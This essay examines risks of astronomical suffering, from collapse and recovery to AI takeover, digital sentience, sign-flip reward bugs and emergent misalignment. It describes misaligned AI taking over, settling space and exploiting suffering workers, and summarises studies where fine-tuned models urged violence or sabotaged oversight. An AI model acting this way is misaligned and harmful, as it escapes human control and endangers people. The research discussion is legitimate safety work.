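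Her best guess was that, if history ran again, the conditions for an industrial revolution would appear about once in 10,000 years. Survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked, such as books, scrap metal and engines to take apart. Allowing for these, she estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years on more pessimistic assumptions. She then asked how likely a natural disaster was to finish humanity off in the meantime. Using the rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, she put the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. (Her longest timescale actually gives just over 96%.)

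These odds are higher than Gloor's partly because Rodriguez assumed that some people had survived, while most of Gloor's doubt was about catastrophes that might kill everyone outright. Her calculation also counts only natural extinction as an obstacle. It leaves out the possibility that a society survives for a very long time without industrialising, or rediscovers engineered viruses and destroys itself. Rodriguez later came to think stagnation somewhat more likely than she had in the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder. She drew heavily on research by Lewis Dartnell and Haydn Belfield, and Belfield later wrote the chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*.

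Luke Kemp, who also studies existential risk, is far more pessimistic. According to the International Environment Forum, he expects the next collapse to be global, swift and irreversible, because people now depend on worldwide infrastructure and face worse threats than their ancestors did. If r were only 0.50, a civilisation that recovered would have to be more than twice as bad as the present one for preventing collapse to reduce suffering. Pessimism about recovery therefore weakens the suffering-based case for preventing collapse, though it gives anyone who values what would be lost a strong reason to prevent it.

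### Would collapse make values and institutions worse?

Nick Beckstead's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015) gives the fullest account of the possible damage. Beckstead argues that disasters killing hundreds of millions of people threaten humanity's long-term potential about as much, in total, as disasters that could kill everyone, because the less extreme disasters are much more likely.

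Beckstead was asking what would stop humanity from achieving a great future, so his conclusion does not directly apply to suffering. Some of the damage he described would keep humanity on Earth. For example, if scientific institutions never returned, people might never develop the technology for space settlement. That would destroy most of humanity's potential, but it would lower r and therefore the risk of astronomical suffering. Other damage would raise s₂. An intolerant culture could come to dominate the world and stay dominant, or states could return to frequent war. He was especially worried that less careful scientists might build superintelligent AI in a violent world, under the direction of an authoritarian government.

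Beckstead had no direct evidence that these things would happen. His case rests on how recent and poorly understood social progress is. Democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and women's equality have advanced mostly in the last few centuries, and scholars disagree about what caused even the technological progress of that period. David Christian, a historian he consulted, told him that some broad features of industrialisation were essentially inevitable for a species that can pass on a lot of knowledge. Another, Joel Mokyr, thought industrialisation had required an unusual scientific culture in Europe that valued experiment and was willing to question authority.

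Mokyr's view affects the break-even condition. If industry depends on a culture like that, fewer societies would recover, but those that did would probably have some of the same openness. The worst societies might stall before they could reach space. I think this is only a weak reason for optimism, because a culture that questions authority can still build factory farms.

Past disasters offer little guidance, because almost none have been large enough. By the estimates Beckstead gives, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 3–5% of the world's population, each world war killed at most 4%, and the Black Death killed between 17% and 45%. Colin Rust, in a comment on Beckstead's post, pointed out that historians usually describe the Black Death as having helped the survivors in Western Europe. Wages rose, serfdom declined and workers could move to employers who paid more.

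Beckstead replied that the plague struck before the period of rapid progress that a modern catastrophe might interrupt. Another reason not to expect similar gains is that the plague killed workers but left fields, tools and buildings intact, so the survivors could demand more. Nuclear war would also destroy much of that property and ruin harvests. Some of the gains after the plague were also temporary, since peasants faced hunger again once the population had grown back.

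The First World War is a less hopeful example. Rust noted that it killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley, disrupted world trade for decades and arguably caused or worsened both the influenza pandemic and the next world war. Older collapses are even harder to compare with a modern one. Grist quotes Kemp as saying that a peasant in Spain may barely have noticed the fall of Rome. People who kept farming through a slow political decline are weak evidence for how survivors would behave if food, electricity and government all failed within weeks.

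Psychologists have only begun to study that situation. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk*, point out that existing work on disasters assumes stable institutions and a coordinated recovery. They propose a framework in which prolonged disruption wears down people's ability to cope in four stages, and they argue that society cannot remain stable without that ability. The framework is theoretical and includes no measurements of trust or support for authoritarian rule after a collapse. It also concerns the survivors rather than later generations. Rodriguez thought that if recovery took longer than a lifetime, much of modern technology and perhaps modern values would be lost, so the people who eventually rebuilt might not inherit the survivors' trauma or principles.

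Another commenter, Soeren Mindermann, suggested that a long delay might even help, because people could use the extra centuries to develop better institutions before they had to deal with advanced AI. Beckstead answered that a catastrophe might slow social progress as much as technology. His best guess was that humanity would be reasonably well prepared for coming dangers if it stayed on its present path. He saw more room for a disaster to make things much worse than much better.

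We can put Tomasik's guesses about an AI race into the break-even condition to see whether a race alone could meet it. If we assume invented probabilities of a race of 50% on the present path and 70% after recovery, a race that makes the future 10% worse than a cautious one would make the rebuilt civilisation only about 2% worse in expectation. If a race makes the future 50% worse, the difference is 8%, which just meets the condition at r = 0.93. At r = 0.80, a race would have to make the future more than about 330% worse. Of Tomasik's four figures, only 1000% is high enough. It gives a difference of 33%, compared with 13% for the 100% figure.

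The chance of a race on the present path matters as much as the chance after a catastrophe. If a race is 90% likely anyway, because companies and governments compete even without a catastrophe, a disaster cannot make it much more likely. Raising the chance from 90% to 95% makes the rebuilt civilisation only 5% worse, even if a race makes the future 1000% worse. Gloor's tentative conclusion looks reasonable on these numbers, but a modest change in any of them would reverse it.

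### Why shelters come out differently from prevention

Tomasik said that his argument for preventing catastrophes did not extend to disaster shelters or space colonies. Preventing a nuclear war avoids conditions that might make people crueller, whereas a shelter helps some people survive into those conditions, and their descendants might later cause astronomical suffering. He added that shelters and colonies might even make catastrophes more likely, because people who expect to recover may take fewer precautions.

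Once the catastrophe has happened, expected suffering is r × s₂. A measure that only raises r therefore increases expected suffering as long as the rebuilt civilisation carries some risk of astronomical suffering, even if it would be better than the present one. Prevention, by contrast, could reduce expected suffering if r × s₂ were high enough. Gloor was accordingly a little more confident here than he was about prevention. He judged that an intervention that only made rebuilding more likely would be negative for downside-focused views, leaving aside moral uncertainty and cooperation with people who hold other values.

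Few real measures only raise r. Gloor's example is research on alternative foods for use after a disaster. If humanity would have recovered anyway, such foods might only make the recovery faster and let it begin from a higher level, because more people, and perhaps more of their institutions, would survive. A food programme that raised r from 0.90 to 0.92 would still reduce expected suffering if it led the rebuilt civilisation to produce just over 2% less suffering. Feeding a whole population so that its government keeps working could plausibly do this, whereas a bunker for the last few hundred people on Earth would mostly raise r.

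Beckstead concluded in earlier work that further efforts on refuges such as bunkers had relatively little potential to improve the odds of recovery from an event that would otherwise cause extinction. The case for bunkers also lacks one of the main arguments for prevention, that nearly everyone alive has a personal stake in avoiding a catastrophe. Gloor points out that people who live through the collapse of civilisation have already suffered an irreversible loss. Whether someone rebuilds several generations later matters mainly to people with an altruistic concern for the distant future, and they disagree about whether rebuilding would be good.

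## If AI kills everyone, does the risk of suffering end?

The argument that human extinction prevents astronomical suffering fails if AI causes the extinction, because the AI would still be running and could cause the suffering itself. It might expand into space, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave the rest of space as empty as it seems to be now. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor points out that nuclear war or an engineered virus would set technology back, perhaps permanently, while superintelligent AI would advance it as far as possible. He expects this advance to lead to space settlement in most cases, though maybe not always.

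An AI that killed everyone would still need some reason to cause suffering afterwards. Few of the goals a misaligned AI might end up with involve suffering, so the concern is mostly that it would cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing something else.

### From an arbitrary goal to computers around every star

An AI that took over the world only to prove as many theorems as possible would have reason to settle space. So would almost any powerful agent, because nearly all matter and energy lie beyond Earth. Gloor expects the AI to turn the raw material there into supercomputers and other useful machinery. The computers would search for proofs, but some would also have to run mines, design spacecraft and plan for trouble. Any suffering would occur inside this work. Since the AI would also have reason to lock in its goal, a mistake in the first system could last billions of years.

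*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. Humanity could in principle reach tens of millions of galaxies. These figures describe what physics might allow, and nobody knows how much of that capacity an AI would use for anything resembling a mind.

Each step in the argument is a tendency with possible exceptions. An AI whose goal was to keep one building at a constant temperature could do so with few resources, although it might still gather more to guard the building. Gloor allows that goals might become harder to preserve as AI systems grow more capable, or that several systems might share control in something like an economy that has drifted away from its human creators. He doesn't find this reassuring, because systems that have to predict one another and react quickly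 may need more of the abilities that go with sentience. A future with many competing AIs could therefore contain more sentient programs than one with a single AI in charge.

### Where the suffering would come from

One proposed source of suffering is the AI's workforce. A superintelligence might delegate tasks to smaller programs, such as robot overseers or robot scientists, and some of these could be suffering subroutines. Sotala and Gloor argue that because evolution arrived at pain as a way to guide animals' behaviour, pain may be the simplest way to do so. If pain were also the most efficient way to make a worker program avoid mistakes, an AI with no objection to suffering would use it.

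Humans might hold back out of empathy, but empathy evolved among creatures that needed one another's help, and an AI in sole control of the future would have no such need. The closest historical comparison is slavery, where slaveholders mostly wanted the labour rather than the suffering, but allowed it because they gave the victims little or no moral weight.

Simulations are another possible source of suffering. Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm an AI would do by creating simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, studying them and then deleting them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent species arise and whether it should expect to meet any. If the simulation were detailed enough, it would repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and eating one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out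 that more detail would make such a simulation more useful for forecasting and more likely to contain beings that can feel. An AI seeking accurate forecasts would therefore tend to run simulations in which beings could suffer, even if it didn't intend to cause suffering.

Learning itself might also cause suffering. Many AI systems learn by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success and a penalty for failure. Gloor mentions that suffering might be connected to powerful ways of learning. If so, a system would suffer most while it was still making mistakes, and an AI that trained new workers for every task would repeat that stage each time. This is the least developed of the three proposals, since a penalty in a computer program is only a number unless something about the system makes it feel bad.

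None of these mechanisms requires malice. A single AI with no rivals could cause all the suffering described so far. War between AI systems could add deliberate cruelty if one side carried out its threats.

### How aligned AI could remove the same sources

An AI that shared human values would have the same uses for workers and simulations, but it would care about what happened to them. Gloor expects such an AI to accept small losses of efficiency to avoid suffering. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations and choose slightly less productive robots that were happy most of the time. Since an indifferent AI would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit, some of the worst outcomes might be avoidable by sacrificing very little efficiency.

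Sotala and Gloor add that an aligned superintelligence could also stop other people from causing suffering. They worry that competition could produce terrible outcomes even if no AI took over. Bostrom gives the example of an economy of uploaded human minds that work constantly. If anxious minds were more productive than happy ones, employers who used happy ones would go out of business. Better technology would also give sadists more victims and let them keep those victims alive indefinitely. An aligned AI with no serious rivals could prevent all of this. A world government might also prevent it, or everyone might gradually come to share the same values, but Sotala and Gloor think neither is likely soon.

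This makes misaligned AI unusual among the threats to human survival. Preventing human extinction, whether from a pandemic or a misaligned AI, keeps open a future in which humans might cause astronomical suffering. In the case of AI, it also removes a system that might have caused such suffering itself.

The benefit depends on the AI's values. If its makers taught it to care only about humans, it could be as indifferent to its worker programs as a misaligned AI. Even concern for all suffering might not be enough. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Spending one day on designing robots that do not suffer would then lose nearly 10^19 potential lives. The AI might launch the suffering robots immediately, even though it would have preferred painless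 ones if they had been ready. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. An AI whose goals are nearly right also poses a separate danger.

### Can a digital mind suffer?

If no computer program can feel anything, most of the argument fails. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main positions. Substrate neutrality is the view that a thing can be conscious whatever it is made of. Biological essentialism is the view that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or particular brain structures. Experts disagree about which is right, and there is no reliable test for whether a given machine is conscious.

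Consciousness alone would not be enough for suffering. Fernandez and colleagues distinguish consciousness from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A machine might be aware of its calculations without any of them feeling good or bad to it, in which case it could not suffer.

The most important recent laboratory evidence concerns consciousness rather than sentience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, draws on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

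The researchers looked for something similar in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. At any moment it holds only a few dozen concepts and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

The researchers then changed the contents of the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the J-space although the prompt did not contain the word, and Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and Claude's answers about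 the country's capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. Several processes were evidently using the same information, as the theory predicts.

When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, Claude still wrote fluently and could pick facts out of a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

These experiments are good evidence that a language model can have some of the functions that accompany consciousness in humans. The researchers take no position on the separate question of whether the model has any experience. They also don't claim to have found the brain's full workspace architecture in Claude. Signals in the brain keep circulating through the same circuits, whereas Claude's workspace operates during a single pass through the network's layers.

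Outside experts drew different conclusions in a set of invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They hold that being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. But they note that Claude has no body that could produce signals of pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of its conversations.

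Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing for the research group Eleos AI, consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found by examining the inner workings of language models, but they remain very uncertain whether these models have experiences. The collection also includes a response from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on another model. This independent check matters because Anthropic was studying its own product.

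The researchers told Claude to copy out a sentence without thinking about a named concept, and it usually failed to keep the concept out of its J-space. The word "damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for a version not yet trained to act as an assistant. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own thinking, although they have not shown that the failure caused the word to appear. The result is not evidence of distress, because we can't tell from a pattern associated with a swear word whether anything felt bad.

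Perhaps the most relevant finding for s-risks is that the J-space emerged during training, presumably because it was useful, without anyone designing it. If functions associated with consciousness can arise this way, an AI that optimized only for performance might create conscious workers by accident. The experiments provide much less support for the further claim that those workers would suffer.

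Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer does not make an AI takeover look much better than a future under human control. If computer programs cannot suffer, filling space with them causes no suffering, whether humans or an AI do it. Both futures then carry less risk of suffering, and most of the remaining risk comes from biological life, which humans might take to other planets out of a love of nature. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems would not have that motive, so if programs cannot suffer, human survival could even be the riskier outcome.

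### Does efficient computation need suffering?

One weakness in the argument from evolution is that evolution could only modify the nervous systems animals already had, whereas an engineer can design a mind from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would always feel good, but better when things were going well. If such minds worked as efficiently as minds that feel pain, an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer the painful design.

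An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to prefer digital workers that cannot suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that an s-risk from digital workers is unlikely by default if minds without suffering are very easy to build. That is reassuring if a civilisation has at least some concern for its workers, because it would then choose painless designs when doing so took little extra effort. An indifferent AI would not make even that effort, so it would use painless designs only if they were at least as efficient and it happened to find them.

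The amount of suffering would also depend on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor note that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that ignored the issue would probably run huge numbers of them. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it would be rarer. In the J-space experiments, Claude could still write and retrieve information when researchers suppressed its workspace, but it could not carry out long chains of reasoning. This suggests that a good deal of useful work can be done without a workspace. If the same division holds for more advanced systems, the routine work of an AI civilisation might involve no consciousness, while its planners and scientists would be more likely to suffer. This extrapolates from one family of language models to machines that nobody has built, so it deserves little confidence.

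### Would the AI also create happiness?

Gloor expects a future under an indifferent AI to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering, because it would involve so much goal-directed activity. If punishment is useful for controlling workers, reward may be too.

An AI's worker programs might have a worse balance of good and bad feelings than humans do. Sotala and Gloor discuss the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that bad emotions produce quick, specific responses, such as fleeing in fear or attacking in anger. On this view, good emotions such as joy encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships that may be useful later. An AI that tightly controlled its workers might want the specific responses but have little use for exploration or friendship. Its workers could then often feel bad and hardly ever feel good. But Fredrickson's hypothesis concerns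 animals that have to look after themselves for a lifetime, and an AI might control its workers by some method that doesn't resemble good or bad emotions.

Carl Shulman has offered a more hopeful argument about the future in general. Some civilisations might deliberately build computers to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, while others might build them to produce as much suffering as possible. If the two kinds are equally efficient, even a slight preference for kindness would result in more pleasure than suffering, and these computers could outweigh everything else that a hedonistic utilitarian cares about. Sotala and Gloor point out that this argument does not apply if a single uncompassionate power stops anyone from building the pleasure computers. An AI that had killed everyone and whose only goal was to prove theorems would be such a power. It would not build suffering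 computers for their own sake either, so the balance of pleasure and suffering would depend on its workers and simulations.

How much the balance of happiness and suffering matters depends on one's values. A classical utilitarian might accept vast suffering if there were enough happiness elsewhere, and so could regard some futures without humans as good.

### What happens to humans in a takeover

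An AI takeover doesn't have to kill anyone. Sotala and Gloor use the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity survives under the control of an AI whose values everyone alive today would consider worthless.

If an AI kills everyone and then settles space, the s-risk from its workers and simulations remains. Sparing eight billion people would barely change the total suffering, because one star might support 10^25 minds. Whether humans live or die matters enormously to them, but by itself it is weak evidence of how much suffering the AI will cause elsewhere.

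Their survival could still be a clue to the AI's goals. If it keeps people alive because it has some concern for them, it might extend that concern to other minds. But it might care only about humans, or keep a few as research subjects or as hostages in a conflict, and in the worst case the survivors would suffer too.

A takeover that never leads to space settlement would usually carry much less s-risk, but how much less depends on how far the AI expands and how much energy it uses. If it stayed on Earth and used modest amounts of energy, any suffering would be limited in scale. If it stayed in the solar system but captured most of the Sun's energy, it could still support far more minds than have ever lived. An AI might also fail soon after killing everyone, perhaps because no one was left to run the power stations it needed, and the result would then resemble extinction by pandemic.

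| Outcome of the takeover | Human fate | Risk of astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and expands | Extinction | Depends on its workers, simulations and conflicts |
| AI keeps humans alive and expands | Permanent loss of control | Much the same, unless human survival reflects wider concern for other minds |
| AI stays on Earth with limited computing | Extinction or loss of control | Low |
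| AI stays in the solar system but uses most of the Sun's energy | Extinction or loss of control | Possibly high |
| AI breaks down after killing everyone | Extinction | Close to that after a deadly pandemic |

### How likely is extinction or takeover by AI?

The available estimates are personal judgements, and they refer to different events.

| Year of estimate | Who made it | What they estimated | Estimate |
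|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Experts in the Global Catastrophic Risks Survey (median) | Extinction caused by AI before 2100 | 5% |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | About 10% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the same tournament (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

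Ord's figure includes takeovers that leave people alive, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone. The other three may include cases without a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that AI could help a malicious person design a biological weapon. If that weapon killed everyone, AI would have contributed to human extinction without leaving behind a machine able to settle space. All four estimates predate the most capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

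Estimates of extinction risk do not measure s-risk. A forecaster who became convinced that a misaligned AI would keep humans as pets should lower their estimate of extinction risk, but would have no reason to expect less suffering among the AI's worker programs. Researchers who focus on s-risks have not agreed on a probability. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks were comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. A later guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Part of the difference may be that Sotala and Gloor also counted futures in which only a small fraction of beings suffer.

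The risk of astronomical suffering from an AI takeover depends on more than the chance of a takeover, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a takeover, an 80% chance that the AI would then expand into space, a 30% chance that digital minds can suffer, and a 30% chance that the AI would use such minds on a vast scale. The chance of astronomical suffering by this route is then 0.36%. Raising each of the last three figures to 90% makes it about 3.6%. Two people who agree on the chance of a takeover could therefore disagree tenfold about the risk of astronomical suffering, mainly because they disagree about whether digital minds can suffer and whether an AI would use them on a vast scale.

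## Can alignment work make the worst outcomes more likely?

An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems would create minds only if they helped with that work. An AI that tried to fill space with happy minds would create as many as it could, and if it misunderstood what makes a mind happy, most of them might suffer. The second AI is a near miss, meaning that its goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that causes much suffering. Alignment research tries to bring an AI's goals closer to human values, which should make AI that is indifferent to minds less likely but could make near misses more likely.

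Most misaligned AI would be indifferent to suffering, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that training that almost succeeds makes suffering matter to the AI's decisions. An error could then lead the AI to seek suffering instead of avoiding it.

### How a goal can be almost right

Brian Tomasik describes a scenario he calls MisconfiguredMinds in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures it builds have slightly abnormal brains and live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The AI doesn't intend this suffering, but the number of victims is enormous because it makes as many of these minds as it can.

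In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor calls a future a "flawed realization" if mistakes in alignment destroy most of its value or even make it actively bad. He suggests that failed attempts at utopia may be more likely to end in dystopia than failures involving arbitrary goals. This could happen if an AI searches for solutions far outside the situations it was trained on, where its criteria for a good outcome no longer match ours. Gloor says this possibility needs more research.

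Tomasik cites a Buddhist custom as evidence that good intentions can backfire in this way. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, so hunters trap birds to sell to them, and often trap the same birds again after their release. This trade would not exist if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he thinks the balance could be different for a powerful AI.

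### What one reversed sign would do

Tomasik's other example, SignFlip, is simpler and much worse. Suppose an AI's goal is a formula, V, that scores every possible future according to human values. The AI chooses the future with the highest score. The scores below are invented.

| Future | V | −V |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing galaxies | 100 | −100 |
| Earth much as it is now | 1 | −1 |
| An empty universe | 0 | 0 |
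| Galaxies full of torment | −100 | 100 |

An AI that maximises V chooses the flourishing galaxies. If a programming mistake replaces V with −V, the galaxies full of torment score highest, and the AI pursues those just as competently. The more accurately V describes what people care about, the more precisely the reversed AI can identify what they would hate most. The same mistake would only make the theorem-proving AI try to prevent proofs.

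Tomasik hopes that this example is unrealistic. A cosmic ray could in principle flip a sign in a computer's memory, but error-correcting memory guards against that, and teams could write the goal independently and compare their versions. Human mistakes are a little more worrying. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The man who answered meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

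A sign error would be especially bad for people who want to reduce suffering, because the universe seems to contain very little suffering compared with what is possible. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that perfectly opposed suffering would remove that millionth, while a sign-reversed AI would create nearly all the suffering possible. Under that assumption, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million.

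Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is right. The safest goal for an AI depends on which mistake people make. One option would be to have the AI maximize only happiness. If someone reversed that goal, the AI would try to eliminate happiness, which does not require torment. But the same goal would be dangerous in MisconfiguredMinds, because the AI would create as many supposedly happy minds as possible. A goal of only preventing suffering would be safer in MisconfiguredMinds but catastrophic in SignFlip.

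### The GPT-2 bug

A sign error of this kind has already happened in an AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to fine-tune, or further train, the language model GPT-2 to write text that people liked. Human labellers chose the best of four possible continuations of a passage, and the researchers used these choices to build a reward that scored new text. They also applied a "KL penalty", which grew as the model's writing moved away from that of the original GPT-2 and helped to keep the text readable.

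The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), gives a formula for the best possible result of this kind of training:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the passage and y is a possible continuation. The original GPT-2 gives that continuation the probability ρ, and the ideal trained model gives it the probability π. The reward is r, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, and a cheerful continuation and a vile one start out equally likely but have rewards of 2 and −2. Training makes the cheerful one e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the vile one. Replacing r with −r does the reverse, making the vile one about 55 times as likely. The text stays fluent in both cases because ρ is still in the formula.

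During the project, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The training signal was probably the reward minus the penalty, so reversing all of it would have rewarded the model for abandoning normal English, and the second reversal cancelled that effect. The model therefore kept writing natural language but optimised for low ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

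After reading about this bug, one forum user returned to the question of outcomes worse than death in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, having previously thought that they would require a "negative miracle." The incident makes sign errors harder to dismiss because it shows that two mistakes can cancel in a way that leaves a system competent but reverses its aim, and that instructions about what to avoid can determine what the system produces.

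The GPT-2 incident is poor evidence about how likely such an error would be in a powerful AI. We can't estimate a rate from one incident, and developers would presumably check a system that could take over the world more carefully than an experimental text generator. GPT-2 also had no plans or power, it produced unpleasant text rather than suffering minds, and anyone who read its output could see something had gone wrong.

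### Emergent misalignment

More recent experiments suggest that a model can become broadly hostile without a reversed sign. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

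*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control for the experiment, in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad hostility largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect also depended on what the examples implied about why someone would write such code.

OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset caused broad misalignment, while matching correct advice did not. When a user wanted money quickly, the model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong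 advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a numerical reward for each answer. These rewards carry far less information than written examples, so they inferred that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. But when they trained a model to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned.

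The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it further on a narrow set of bad examples strengthens the villainous characters. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

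*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that the relevant patterns exist before fine-tuning. The table gives results from experiments that changed these patterns directly and from one that used more training.

| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Blocked the persona patterns during bad training | Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0% |
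| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Added the patterns to a model without bad training | Misalignment rose to as much as 45.4% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Strengthened single patterns in aligned models | Misalignment reached up to 62% |
| Wang and colleagues | Retrained a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples | Misalignment disappeared |

These percentages are measurements, but they come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. Domingues and colleagues warn that many studies use fewer than about fifty questions, and that results change with the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. When the researchers tested eight models on thirteen training datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved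 in quite different ways.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that we should explain it by how models generalise from their training data, without treating them as people. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the data imply, or the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each account rests on a different mix of models and data, so nobody can yet test the accounts against one another.

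If the persona explanation is right, it gives the near-miss argument some support, because a helpful model would already contain the makings of a hostile one. But it doesn't show that a powerful AI would cause an s-risk. The researchers deliberately chose training data that were wrong, whereas a near miss would come from an honest attempt to align an AI. The models gave hostile answers to some questions, but nobody showed that they had a stable goal of causing suffering. Villains in stories mostly want money or power, so an AI that imitated one might resemble an ordinary misaligned AI more than SignFlip. To cause an s-risk, such an AI would also have to escape human control and create or control vast numbers of beings that could suffer.

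The success of retraining is encouraging, though perhaps less so than it looks. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, so a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when something in the conversation triggers it.

### When an AI serves the wrong people

An AI could also do exactly what its makers wanted and still cause vast suffering, if those makers were cruel, indifferent or too hurried. Gloor imagines one future in which the people in charge follow an ideology of hatred toward certain groups, and another in which a distorted form of libertarianism gives everyone huge resources to use as they please.

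The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an AI that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. Most people might use theirs well, but a few would not. If one person in a million wanted to torture others, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 of them. If one star can support 10^25 minds, and each of these people had a single star, together they would have room for 8 × 10^28 victims. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but even one such person would have room for 10^25 victims.

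Indifference could do similar damage even without sadists. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in the flaws in those values. People today tolerate factory farming, so an AI that shared their values might tolerate something similar on a far larger scale.

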